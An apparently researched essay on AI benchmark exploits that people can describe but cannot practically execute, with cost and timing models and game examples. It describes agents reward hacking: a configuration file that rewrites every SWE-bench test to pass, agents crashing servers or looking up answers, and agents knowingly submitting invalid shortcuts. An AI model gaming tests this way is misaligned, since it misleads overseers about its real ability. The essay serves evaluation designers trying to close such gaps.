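# Exploits that humans can see but cannot execute, and why human baselines understate them

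## What it means to see an exploit and be unable to carry it out

An exploit is a way to get a task's reward or reach its end that the task's designer did not intend and would not accept as a solution. Some exploits are easy to find and use. A person can spot and fully describe others but still fail to carry them out, because they require faster movements than people can make or more attempts than anyone would be willing to make. A program may not share those limits, so it may easily cheat on a task that people could not. This matters to anyone who uses human trials to decide whether a test of an AI system is sound.

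Developers and evaluators find out what an AI system can do by giving it tasks, such as repairing a software bug, breaking into a practice server, or reaching the end of a game level. The task's designer has an idea of what counts as doing it properly, and a scoring rule, usually a program, determines whether a result earns the reward. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring method. The system under test is often an agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions in the task by itself, such as a language model that can run commands and read the results, or a program that plays a console game. Running code gives an agent a very flexible way to act on its surroundings and, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out, many new chances to find unintended solutions.

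*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The agent submits a change to a project's code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests in the same sealed-off copy of the project that the change has just altered. The change can include a nine-line configuration file, placed where the testing tool loads it automatically, that rewrites every test result to a pass. The benchmark restores its own test files before scoring but leaves the new file alone. Nearly every task then counts as solved, even though none of the bugs have been fixed. The paper calls this reward hacking, the common name for getting a high score without doing the intended task.

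Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, prefer the word cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the result. In their logs, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, some agents looked up answers on the internet. Others were supposed to use a particular security hole in a server but instead flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted this as a success. On that benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs showed a success of this kind.

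Both definitions describe something an agent does, but the exploit is a feature of the task and exists whether or not anybody uses it. A person can therefore know about an exploit and be unable to use it. The nine-line file is not an example of this, since any competent programmer could type it in.

### Four jobs for a human trial

Before a task goes into use, its designer often asks a person, called a pilot tester, to try it. When a person's performance is recorded as a standard for judging machines, it becomes a human baseline. A single trial can serve as both a pilot test and a baseline, which is part of the problem, because human trials can have four different purposes, and these require different things of the person.

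One job of a human test run is to check that the instructions are clear and the task works. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who wrote tasks for that AI evaluation organisation, called for a tester with some skill in the field who had not written the task and knew nothing about the solution beyond the prompt. Such a person will run into any missing file or ambiguous sentence. According to the guide, the same run would ideally also reveal any loophole that lets an agent cheat, so finding loopholes was a secondary job for a tester who was mainly trying to finish the task.

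Human baselines are also used to measure difficulty, and for that purpose the time people take matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates the length of most of its tasks by the geometric mean of the times skilled people took in successful attempts. It then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. A tester who spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the scoring program would distort that measurement.

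A trial can also set a reference score. For one group of eight-hour research tasks, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold an agent had to reach at the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours. Because this design fixes the time, the threshold depends on effort, and a half-hearted tester lowers it.

Looking for exploits is a separate task, and it needs someone who is allowed to win by any means. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, recommends a separate "please hack" run, followed by a reading of what the agent tried. That run doesn't measure how long an honest solution takes. A tester who worked honestly against the clock has hardly looked for exploits, so a report of finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

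Published baselines rarely make it easy to tell which job people were doing, or under what conditions. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. They found that the methods were not rigorous enough to support firm comparisons between people and models, and that the documentation was too thin for a reader to assess the differences in performance. Many benchmarks have no human baseline at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without.

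Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images, in *HumanVQA*. They found that 52 had no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one of the 101 stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in the reports, not proof that the studies were careless, which seems right. But the missing details matter a good deal. When they showed people the same images under different conditions, accuracy varied by 14 percentage points overall and by as much as 24 on one benchmark. Thirteen of the 20 models they tested beat people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

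If human success rates depend this much on the conditions, human failures probably do too, including failures to carry out an exploit.

### When an exploit is executable

Some of this can be made exact. Suppose that one try at an exploit succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, where *c* covers wages, computing time and anything else the actor gives up. Suppose also that the tries are independent, so that past failures change nothing. Let *N* be the expected number of tries up to the first success. The actor always makes one try, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the actor is back at the start. That gives

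N = 1 + (1 − p)N, and so N = 1/p.

The expected cost of the first success is therefore *c*/*p*. If success is worth *V* to the actor, the route is profitable on average when *c*/*p* is below *V*, and the exploit is then executable for that actor. Equivalently, a single try has to cost less than it returns on average (*c* < *pV*). An actor who knows *p* and finds the first try worthwhile has no reason to stop after a run of failures unless the money runs out.

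Suppose an exploit works once in 10,000 tries and is worth $200. Each try takes a person one minute, which costs $0.50 at a wage of $30 an hour. Success takes 10,000 tries on average, or about 167 hours. That is a month of full-time work and $5,000 in wages, so the person loses $4,800 on average. An agent that can make each try for $0.01 spends $100 on average and comes out $100 ahead.

At $0.50 a try and a prize of $200, the person should attempt any exploit that works more often than once in 400 tries. For the agent, the threshold is once in 20,000. If an exploit's odds fall between those two figures, the person can understand it perfectly and still be right to leave it alone, while the agent is right to pursue it. Raising the prize does not close this gap, because it lowers both thresholds by the same factor and their ratio stays equal to the ratio of the two costs per try.

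The example gives both actors the same *p*, which favors the person. For a button press that has to fall within a sixtieth of a second, a program's chance of success may be close to one and a person's very small, so *p*, like *c*, has to be estimated separately for each actor. People can also have the advantage. Bercovich notes that language models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but can stall completely on an interactive text screen that people find straightforward. The tester might therefore be able to execute an exploit behind such a screen when the agent could not.

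The fifty-fold cost gap is made up, and real gaps vary. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, compares costs on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.2, a model since superseded, cost $1.90 per task. People received $5 per task, plus an attendance fee of $115 to $150. The per-task gap is less than threefold, but the attendance fee makes it much wider for people who attempt only a few puzzles. The model was solving the puzzles honestly, so it had to work out each answer afresh. Repeating a known exploit should often be far cheaper, since an agent can write a script once and let it run.

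Results also vary around the average. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 tries cost the agent $100 and give only about a 63% chance of at least one success. Reaching 95% takes around 30,000 tries, or $300. The rule still holds for an actor who makes many such bets, but one with exactly $100 to spend will fail more than a third of the time.

Tries are also not always independent. People improve with repetition and then get tired. A systematic search that never repeats a failed option needs about half as many tries on average as blind guessing. Computer security engineers have long used a similar comparison, called the work factor, between the effort needed to get round a protection and the attacker's resources. A person typing in all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords one at a time would need several weeks, but a machine that tests a million a second would finish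 in under half a second.

Wang and colleagues build such a condition into BenchJack, their program for auditing benchmarks. BenchJack may only construct exploits that use information a model can observe and actions the model can take during the evaluation. An equivalent rule for human testers would have to specify which humans' abilities count.

### Unseen, refused and impossible routes

Testers may finish a task without exploiting it because the exploit takes too much effort, or because nobody noticed it. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular published agent benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, it produced exploits that scored nearly full marks without solving a single task. Some designers may have known of a weakness and judged it tolerable, but with so many flaws, most were probably oversights. An unseen exploit can have a tiny *c*/*p* for people and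 programs alike, and the remedy is to look for it.

An unseen exploit can be hard to distinguish from one that a person sees but cannot execute when finding the route is the hard part. For example, a tester might know that one input in some very large set makes a game skip to its ending, but have no idea which. That tester has seen the exploit but lacks the means to complete it. Another tester who has never considered that such an input might exist has not seen it. Neither tester's results would show the exploit, so the only way to tell the two cases apart would be to ask them.

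People also decline to use some exploits that they could carry out. In a die-roll task, for example, a participant rolls a die and reports the number, with the option to misreport it. Lying takes no skill and almost no time, so *p* is close to one and *c* is close to zero, and any honesty is a refusal to lie, not an inability to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a study in which 390 people did such a task themselves and also wrote instructions for human and machine agents to do it for them. The researchers predicted that fewer people would choose honesty when they delegated than when they reported for themselves. Delegating doesn't change anyone's ability to misreport a roll, so any difference would come from willingness.

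An agent may use an exploit that a human tester would refuse to use on principle. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. The agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were synthetic and covered just three families of exploit, so the rate may not carry over to other work, but the result still gives reason to doubt that a tester's refusal predicts what an agent will do.

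Counting refusal as part of *c*, as a bad conscience or the risk of losing one's pay, would work arithmetically but would hide the difference between what an agent is willing to do and what it is able to do. A change of prompt or training can alter an agent's willingness overnight, while its ability depends on its tools and the resources each attempt takes. A designer who relies on an agent not carrying out an exploit therefore needs to know whether the agent is unwilling or unable.

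Other routes do not work for anybody. Their *p* is zero, so they fail however little effort each try takes. *Dragster*, a racing game released for the Atari 2600 console in 1980, is a famous case, though it concerns a record time rather than an exploit. For decades the record was 5.51 seconds, credited to Todd Rogers in 1982. According to TASVideos (2018), an archive of playthroughs made with software tools, two players known as MrWint and Omnigamer took the game's program apart to learn how Rogers had done it. They concluded that the game's internal rules make 5.51 impossible and that the fastest possible time is 5.57. The scorekeeping body Twin Galaxies removed the record and banned Rogers.

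Settling the matter took an analysis of the program, because more attempts by hand would not have been enough. If an exploit works once in 10,000 tries, a tester who tries it once a minute for an eight-hour day has about a 95% chance of failing all 480 times, compared with 100% if the exploit were impossible. The tester therefore learns almost nothing from a day of failure about whether the exploit is impossible or merely rare. That difference matters a great deal to an agent that can spend a cent on each try.

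### A script, a thousand hours, an emulator

The definition is harder to apply when the person has help. Suppose the tester in the $200 example writes a script that makes each try for $0.01, as the agent does. Writing the script adds a fixed cost *F*, so the exploit is now profitable when *F* + *c*/*p* is below *V*. If the script takes two hours to write, the total is $60 in wages plus $100 in tries, and an exploit that was far too expensive by hand becomes profitable. The script is worth writing only if it takes less than three hours and twenty minutes, since at four hours, for example, the total rises to $220.

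So whether a human can execute this exploit depends on how quickly that person writes code and whether the rules of the trial allow it. They may well allow it, since METR encouraged its testers to use AI tools to finish faster and asked them to record which ones they used. A tester with a coding assistant might write the script in minutes, which would remove most of the difference in effort between the person and the agent.

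Practice can raise *p* or shorten each try. A thousand hours at one difficult move might improve the odds from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and a success would then cost $50. But at $30 an hour, the practice itself costs $30,000. Someone who trained for this purpose would need 200 successes, at a gain of $150 each, to get the money back. A hobbyist who has already put in the hours doesn't have to recover that cost and can execute the exploit today. A designer is unlikely to pay for 1,000 hours of training for a pilot test, but might easily hire a tester who happens to have it and get a different answer from the previous tester's.

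Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence of how much familiarity can speed up a task. They had outside contractors and a project's regular maintainers fix the same problems in the project's code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes got full marks. The comparison covers only a few problems and is about knowing a codebase, so it's only a rough guide to how much practicing a single physical move would help. Even if practice made someone 18 times faster, the $5,000 exploit would still cost about $280, which is too much.

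Tools can help a player more than practice can, because they change what an attempt involves. An emulator is software that imitates a game console, and a player can pause it, copy its state and inspect its memory. If an exploit takes ten hard moves in a row, the chance of doing it on a real console is the product of ten small probabilities. On an emulator, the player can save after each move and repeat only the one that failed. In *Dragster*, players with such tools reached the limit of 5.57 seconds. When Kotaku reported on the dispute, the best time with video evidence was 5.61, shared by five people.

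It is debatable whether the emulator run is a human performance, because people chose every input but nobody had to enter them at full speed. TASVideos requires anyone who republishes its recordings to label them prominently as tool-assisted. Labelling seems sensible for human baselines too, where the tools can be much simpler than an emulator. On one benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is about 99%, but Kang and colleagues measured 61% at best on a sample of the same questions. They suspect that some details were too small to make out at a fixed size on a screen, and they advise letting people zoom in.

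Pay also affects human baselines. Kwa and colleagues report that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more. Measured the same way as the models, the contractors succeeded half the time on tasks about an hour and a half long, although the scheme paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low and attribute much of the shortfall to the incentives. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already argued for better training and higher pay for the people behind baselines, similar to the effort that goes into improving the systems. A tester who gives up on an honest task when the pay stops being worth it will presumably give up on a tedious exploit even sooner.

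Part of the remedy is record-keeping. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, how the evaluators recruited them and the conditions under which they worked. A claim that humans cannot execute an exploit needs at least as much detail, because it depends on their tools, time and pay. For example, a person who earns $30 an hour and tries the $200 exploit by hand once a minute would lose money on it, but the same person would not lose money with a script that takes two hours to write.

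## Timing: inputs that must land on a single frame

A console game redraws its screen about 60 times a second, so each redraw, or frame, lasts about 16.6 milliseconds. The game normally reads the controller once per frame, so a press one millisecond before a reading has the same effect as a press 15 milliseconds before it, while a press one millisecond after it counts for the next frame. Some exploits work only if a press registers on one particular frame. Players call this a frame-perfect input, and they have about 16.6 milliseconds to make it.

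Nobody can hit a one-frame window by reacting to something on the screen, because human reactions take about 300 milliseconds, or 18 frames. Players have to anticipate the moment and start the press in advance, so it lands a little early or late, by a different amount each time. A program playing through an emulator avoids this because the emulator can stop after every frame and wait for the next input. If the program's input list has "press jump on frame 1,204", the press lands on that frame every time. The program can play back ten such inputs as reliably as one.

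### The odds for a human hand

Suppose a player aims at the middle of a window of width *w*, and the timing errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the presses scatter. A press succeeds if its error lies between −*w*/2 and *w*/2. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The curve is symmetric, so Φ(−*x*) = 1 − Φ(*x*), and the chance of success is

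p = Φ(w/2s) − Φ(−w/2s) = 2Φ(w/2s) − 1.

If an exploit needs *k* such presses in a row and they are independent, the sequence succeeds with probability *p*^*k* and takes 1/*p*^*k* tries on average.

If a player's timing has a spread of 15 milliseconds, *w*/2*s* is about 0.55 and a single frame-perfect press succeeds about 42% of the time. A sequence of ten such presses succeeds only about once in 5,900 tries. At 30 seconds a try, that is 49 hours of play on average, which a determined hobbyist might accept but a hired tester almost certainly would not. With a spread of 30 milliseconds, a single press succeeds 22% of the time and the full sequence about once in 4.1 million tries.

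Doubling the spread roughly halved the odds of one press but cut the odds of the sequence by a factor of 700. Doubling the window would offset this, because the odds depend only on the ratio of *w* to *s*. If the game accepted each press on either of two neighbouring frames, the player with the 30-millisecond spread would be back to one success in 5,900. A designer who wants to know whether people can execute a timing exploit therefore needs the exact width of the window and the number of presses, since a description like "it needs very fast fingers" could fit an exploit that takes an evening or one that takes several lifetimes.

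### Measured timing errors

The spreads of 15 and 30 milliseconds are illustrative, and measurements suggest that both are too low for most people. *Thresholds of Auditory-Motor Coupling Measured with a Simple Task* reports that when people tapped along with a regular beat, the average spread was 19.9 milliseconds for pianists, 19.3 for brass players and 37.4 for non-musicians. The table applies the formula to the figures for pianists and non-musicians, alongside the two illustrative values.

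| Timing spread | One press succeeds | Ten in a row succeed | Average time at 30 seconds a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms (illustration) | 42% | 1 in 5,900 | 49 hours |
| 19.9 ms (pianists) | 32% | 1 in 80,000 | 670 hours |
| 30 ms (illustration) | 22% | 1 in 4.1 million | 3.9 years without a break |
| 37.4 ms (non-musicians) | 18% | 1 in 36 million | 34 years without a break |

At a wage of $30 an hour, the average pianist would cost about $20,000 per success. Spreads varied between pianists with a standard deviation of 4.9 milliseconds, so a pianist with a spread of 15 milliseconds is clearly steadier than most of the group. The non-musicians varied much more, and some were probably as steady as a typical pianist. Two testers hired from the same pool could have odds that differ by a factor of several hundred.

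The formula also assumes that people aim at the centre of the window, and they usually don't. In the same tapping test, non-musicians were 22.5 milliseconds early on average, which is more than a whole frame. With an average error of *b*, the chance of success becomes

p = Φ((w/2 − b)/s) − Φ((−w/2 − b)/s).

Tapping early lowers the non-musicians' chance of landing one press on the frame from about 18% to 15%, and their chance of landing all ten from one in 36 million to about one in 210 million. The habit seems to be general. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, a comparison across 15 countries, reports it for every group of participants. But a player who sees that the presses keep registering too soon can learn to aim later, so the variation from press to press probably matters more than the tendency to tap early.

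There is fairly good evidence that response timing follows a bell curve. In *Modelling Error Rates in Temporal Pointing*, Lee and Oulasvirta (2016) asked 20 people to press a key or touch a pad while a blinking circle was visible, for 50 to 200 milliseconds at a time. They also modelled errors by laying a normal distribution over a time window, and about 80% of the response distributions they collected were statistically normal.

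### Cues, rhythm and practice

A person's spread also depends on the task. In Lee and Oulasvirta's model, it grows in proportion to the wait before the press, at about 7% for a keyboard and 5.6% for participants with a musical background. After a wait of 900 milliseconds, that gives spreads of about 63 and 50 milliseconds, much larger than in the tapping test. This is presumably partly because people keep time better with sounds than with lights, as earlier research had found. Shorter waits help only up to a point, since the error rate went up again when the circle blinked every 600 milliseconds.

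People time an input much more accurately when they can see the target coming. In *Moving Target Selection*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) had 18 people click a mouse button while a point of light was inside a marked stretch of an LED strip. The light passed every two seconds and stayed in the marked stretch for 100 milliseconds. People missed 70.5% of the time when the light stayed dark until it reached the marked stretch, and 28.6% of the time when they could see it coming for a quarter of a second.

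The same researchers reanalysed data from Flappy Bird, a phone game in which each tap makes a bird hop and the player steers it through gaps between pillars. The player can see the target throughout, and some gaps allowed only about 21 milliseconds for a well-timed hop. Their fitted values imply a spread of roughly 13 milliseconds in tap timing when hops are about three-quarters of a second apart. With that spread, ten frame-perfect presses would succeed about once in 1,650 tries, or 14 hours of play. This estimate is shaky because it depends on a model, and Lee and Oulasvirta's earlier model implied a spread of about 6 milliseconds for the same data, though Lee and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Still, a patient person could well manage an exploit with a clear visual cue even if they couldn't manage the same presses without one.

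Rhythm makes the assumption of independence doubtful, and it can raise or lower the odds of success. A steady beat helps a player who can hear or see it. Without one, small errors can accumulate. When the tappers had to continue after the beat stopped, the pianists' intervals varied by 17.9 milliseconds. If such errors accumulated from one interval to the next, the spread after ten intervals would be about 57 milliseconds. The presses that an exploit needs may also be unevenly spaced.

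Variation in a player's form, on the other hand, makes success in a long sequence more likely than the formula suggests. Suppose a player's timing has a spread of 15 milliseconds in half of the attempts at a ten-press sequence and 37.4 milliseconds in the other half. The average press then succeeds 30% of the time, and raising that average to the tenth power gives one success in about 180,000 attempts. The true rate is about one in 11,700, because nearly all the successes come from the half with the smaller spread. A designer who calculated the odds from a tester's average hit rate would therefore overestimate the difficulty by a factor of about 15.

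Practice also seems to reduce the spread. In 20 of the 21 pairs of groups in the 15-country comparison, musicians tapped more steadily than non-musicians from the same country. *A Tablet-Based Assessment of Rhythmic Ability* puts the difference at 15 milliseconds. Training may not account for the whole difference, since people with good timing may be more likely to take up music and stay with it. These studies tested general timing, and a player who has drilled one trick for months may well do better at it than a pianist does at tapping to a beat. The table is therefore a better guide to a newly hired tester than to a dedicated player.

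### A million points in Q*bert

The best-known case of a program finding a strange exploit in an old game comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), though it is a less clear example of a timing exploit than it first appears. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained programs to play eight Atari games using an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. They started with a neural network defined by about 1.7 million numbers. In each round, they made 798 copies with small random changes, let each copy play the game, and averaged the 50 best copies into the next version. The game scores were the only feedback. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

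One of the games was Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. The best network finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, but the game didn't move on to the second level, and the score rose to nearly one million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

The network couldn't execute the exploit reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test runs, each of which began with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which it did nothing. Its average score was about 263,000, and the networks from the other two training runs averaged only 16,700 and 5,100.

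These failures show that the exploit depended on the exact state of the game, which a delay at the start was enough to change. Timing was probably part of it, but the experiment doesn't separate timing from the route or the positions of the enemies. The program also chose one action every four frames and held it for all four, so it never had to aim at a single frame. The bug seems to have been unseen as well as hard to time. Someone watching a recording would see a series of hops without knowing which mattered, and even the researchers could not say. That makes it a borderline case of an exploit that people can see but can't execute.

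The program learned another trick in the same experiments, and this one was easy to see. When an enemy was right next to it, the program jumped off the pyramid because the enemy would follow and die. The kill earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the program kept repeating the trick. A person can easily understand this and could at least try it.

### Slow models and fast scripts

Atari software of this kind waits for the program's next action, so it doesn't matter how long the network takes to choose. Language-model agents often play games that keep running while they look at a screenshot, think, and send an action. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds, or more than 360 frames, per call to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with the model set to think only briefly. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) reports about 19 seconds per response for the same model.

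Zhao and colleagues tested the model on 40 browser games in which a player who does nothing soon loses health, a life or the whole attempt. With an existing harness (the software that shows a model the screen and carries out its actions) that allowed at most one action per call, the model won 56.7% of the time when the game paused for it to think, but 16.7% when the game kept running while it thought.

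Ordinary computer work has similar timing problems on a slower scale. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long tasks in desktop, phone and web applications. The best agent completed 68.5% of them, against 77.3% for people. Common errors included acting before a page had finished loading and typing into a dialog box that had just popped up. Misread screens and unsaved work were also common, and the paper does not report what share of the failures came from timing. Still, an agent that clicks before a window has loaded seems unlikely to beat a human tester at tasks that require quick, well-timed inputs.

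Agents can get round their slowness by writing a program that acts for them. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small real-time games for *Gym-Anything-RT*. In real time, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them when it had to choose every action itself and 31% when it could run its own code. It passed 75% when the games paused. In one game, the player must type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. The model wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, faster than most people could react. Even so, one author solved 45% of a sample of 20 games on first sight. That is one person and a small sample, but it suggests that people can still beat an agent at real-time play even when it can write scripts.

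Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol a similar ability, letting it write either a short controller program that monitored the screen and kept playing without further calls to the model, or a fixed list of key presses to send in order. Its success rate in the 40 hostile games rose from 16.7% to 62.5%. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a model wrote a program and revised it between attempts. The programs averaged 47.8% progress across 170 game tasks, compared with 30.9% for a small model trained to control the game directly. The comparison somewhat favors the programs, because each of their scores was the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the trained model had a single three-minute attempt.

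None of these systems is precise enough for a frame-perfect input. Zhao and colleagues' controllers take about 0.4 seconds per step, or 24 frames. Qiu and colleagues send actions on a 200-millisecond clock, or one every 12 frames. If each press were equally likely to land on any of those 12 frames, the system would get ten in a row right about once in 62 billion tries, and the average non-musician holding a controller would do far better.

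A language-model agent that has to play a running game through screenshots has almost no chance of pulling off a timing exploit, because it responds too slowly. It can time every press exactly if it can install a script inside an emulator that advances one frame at a time, unless the designer has added something like sticky actions, which make the game randomly repeat the previous input. The model is no faster in the emulator, but its slowness doesn't matter there because it does its thinking before the presses start.

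Whether an agent can execute a timing exploit therefore depends a good deal on the evaluation's rules. Shen and colleagues let agents send mouse and keyboard commands with pauses and simple loops, but forbade scripts that take screenshots or search the screen for a button. An agent under those rules can time its clicks in advance but can't write a program that reacts to what is on the screen. In Aggarwal and Welleck's main test, the models could not run code at all. A designer who relies on timing to block an exploit should check whether the agent can run code, how finely that code can control the input, and whether the game pauses while the agent decides what to do. If the game pauses for the agent but ran at full speed for the human tester, the tester's failure is very weak evidence that the agent would fail too. Limiting how fast the agent may react would make the two conditions more alike.

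The checks should also cover shortcuts that make fast reactions unnecessary. While building their games, Aggarwal and Welleck had separate agents look for shortcuts such as a brake that stops the moving parts, or motion so regular that a player could work out the solution beforehand. Regular motion especially helps a program, which can calculate the right moment once and schedule the press, while a person may notice the same pattern and still press at the wrong time.

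Writing scripts helped Zhao and colleagues' agent mainly because it could fail, revise the script if necessary, and play again at full speed. Without restarts, the agent won 11.7% of its runs at the hostile games with scripts and 8.3% with one action per call. With up to 20 restarts, it won 54.2% with scripts and 15.8% without them.

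## Trial volume and brute-force search

Twenty restarts were a great help to Zhao and colleagues' script-writing agent. A rare exploit can gain even more from repetition, because it only has to work once. Let *p* be the chance that a single try works, and suppose the tries are independent. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance *P* of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

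Solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed for a chosen *P*:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − P) / p.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* tries and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/*p*.

The earlier exploit works once in 10,000 tries, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 30,000 tries. At one try a minute, a person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If 1,000 copies of an agent split the work and each try takes ten seconds, each copy makes 30 tries and they finish in five minutes.

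Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work, since the 1,000 copies still use about 83 hours of running time in total. A designer could also hire 1,000 people to make the same tries in half an hour. At $30 an hour, they would cost $15,000, compared with $300 for the agents at the earlier figure of $0.01 a try.

### When the odds differ between tasks

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which doesn't hold for averages taken over many tasks. Zhao and colleagues' script-writing agent won 11.7% of the time without restarts. The formula predicts that it would win 93% of the time with a first attempt and 20 restarts, but it won 54.2%. For the agent limited to one action per call, the formula predicts 84%, but it won 15.8%. Some games were probably fairly easy for the agent and others almost impossible, so more tries at the hard ones achieved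 little.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when the chance of success varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average chance gives an upper bound on the actual success rate. Suppose one task has an exploit that works once in 100 tries and another has one that works once in a million. After 1,000 tries at each, the agent has almost certainly broken the first task and almost certainly not the second, so its success rate is about 50%. The average chance per try is about one in 200, for which the formula gives 99%.

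The formula is much more accurate for a single task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked it on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to get past models' safety training. On each problem or prompt, the chance of success approached certainty exponentially fast with repeated tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them usually rose much more slowly because a few had a tiny chance of success per try. A designer who wants to know whether repeated tries will break a particular task therefore needs that task's *p*.

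Making many tries also helps only if something can recognise a success. Bay and Yearick distinguish between producing a right answer somewhere among many tries and picking it out, and they find that picking it out is the bottleneck. In their analysis, an agent that isn't told whether its answers are right and must submit just one can do little better than choose its most common answer, however many it has produced. Many exploits avoid this problem because success is visible, as when a game's score jumps or a set of tests passes. If an agent can't see its score and may submit only once, thousands of private tries may be little more useful than one.

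### Saving progress between steps

Saved progress can reduce the number of tries much more than extra copies can. Suppose an exploit takes *k* steps in a row, each with probability *p* of success. A player who starts over after every failure needs 1/*p*^*k* full attempts on average. With savestates, the player saves after each successful step and repeats only the next one. Each step then takes 1/*p* tries on average, and the whole chain takes *k*/*p*.

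At the 42% chance per press from the earlier timing example, the ten-press sequence takes about 5,900 full attempts on average, but only about 24 single presses if each press can be retried without repeating the earlier ones.

| Presses in a row | Full attempts, starting over each time | Single presses, with savestates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 12 |
| 10 | 5,900 | 24 |
| 20 | 34 million | 48 |

The figure without savestates is in full attempts and the figure with them is in presses, and a full attempt can contain several presses. A player who stops at the first miss makes about 1.7 presses per attempt, so the 5,900 attempts contain about 10,000 presses, which is still around 400 times as many as with savestates.

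Savestates also remove most of the advantage of skill. For the ten-press sequence, the average non-musician would need about 36 million full attempts without savestates but about 57 presses with them. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns use savestates this way, and a run's re-recording count is the number of times they reloaded.

The reduction in attempts depends on knowing whether each step has worked. If the result only shows at the end, the player may save a mistake and build on it, and the expected number of attempts rises back towards 1/*p*^*k*. In a game without randomness, a program also has to change something after each reload, because the same input from the same state fails the same way every time.

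Game-playing research showed how far random tries can get with this help. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of game states. It picks a promising state, restores the emulator to it, takes random actions from there, and adds any new kinds of state to the archive. This first phase alone found input sequences that beat human scores in all 55 Atari games tested. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, it reached 24,758 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 11,618 for the best earlier method. The paper doesn't separate exploits from honest play, but a search that keeps whatever scores well would keep either.

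Language-model agents now have similar tools for ordinary computer work. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs and can also reverse changes the agent made on outside services, such as database edits. After a reload, the agent still has notes on what it tried and how it failed, so it can avoid repeating its mistakes. In a Mario game, an agent that retried from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. This result comes from a single game, and the agent earned its score by playing, not by using an exploit. But the system added only 1% to 3% to completion times in the administration tasks tested, so the added time is unlikely to stop anyone from using it.

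### The Brute

The Brute, a program that played Atari games, is an unusually pure early example of search by volume. Some of the researchers behind the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for letting programs play Atari games, first described it briefly in 2015. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explained it in full. At the time, each game in that software always started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. A list of inputs that worked once would therefore work every time, and the Brute was built to find such a list.

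The program stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action the program has tried. Each branch leads to a node that represents the full sequence of actions and screens so far. For each action tried at a node, the program records what happened next and how many points the action earned.

One sample of each action is enough, because the same action after the same history always gives the same result. In a game with randomness, the program would need many samples to estimate each action's average result. These samples would also be hard to collect, because the chance of returning to the exact same history shrinks exponentially with its length.

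When a game ends, the program works backwards from the last action to the first and updates the value of each one:

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b).

Here *q*(*h*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, *r* is the number of points the action earns immediately, and *h*′ is the resulting history. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the maximum covers only the actions *b* that the program has already tried after *h*′. This makes *q* the best total the program has found after taking *a* from *h*, which may be lower than the best possible total.

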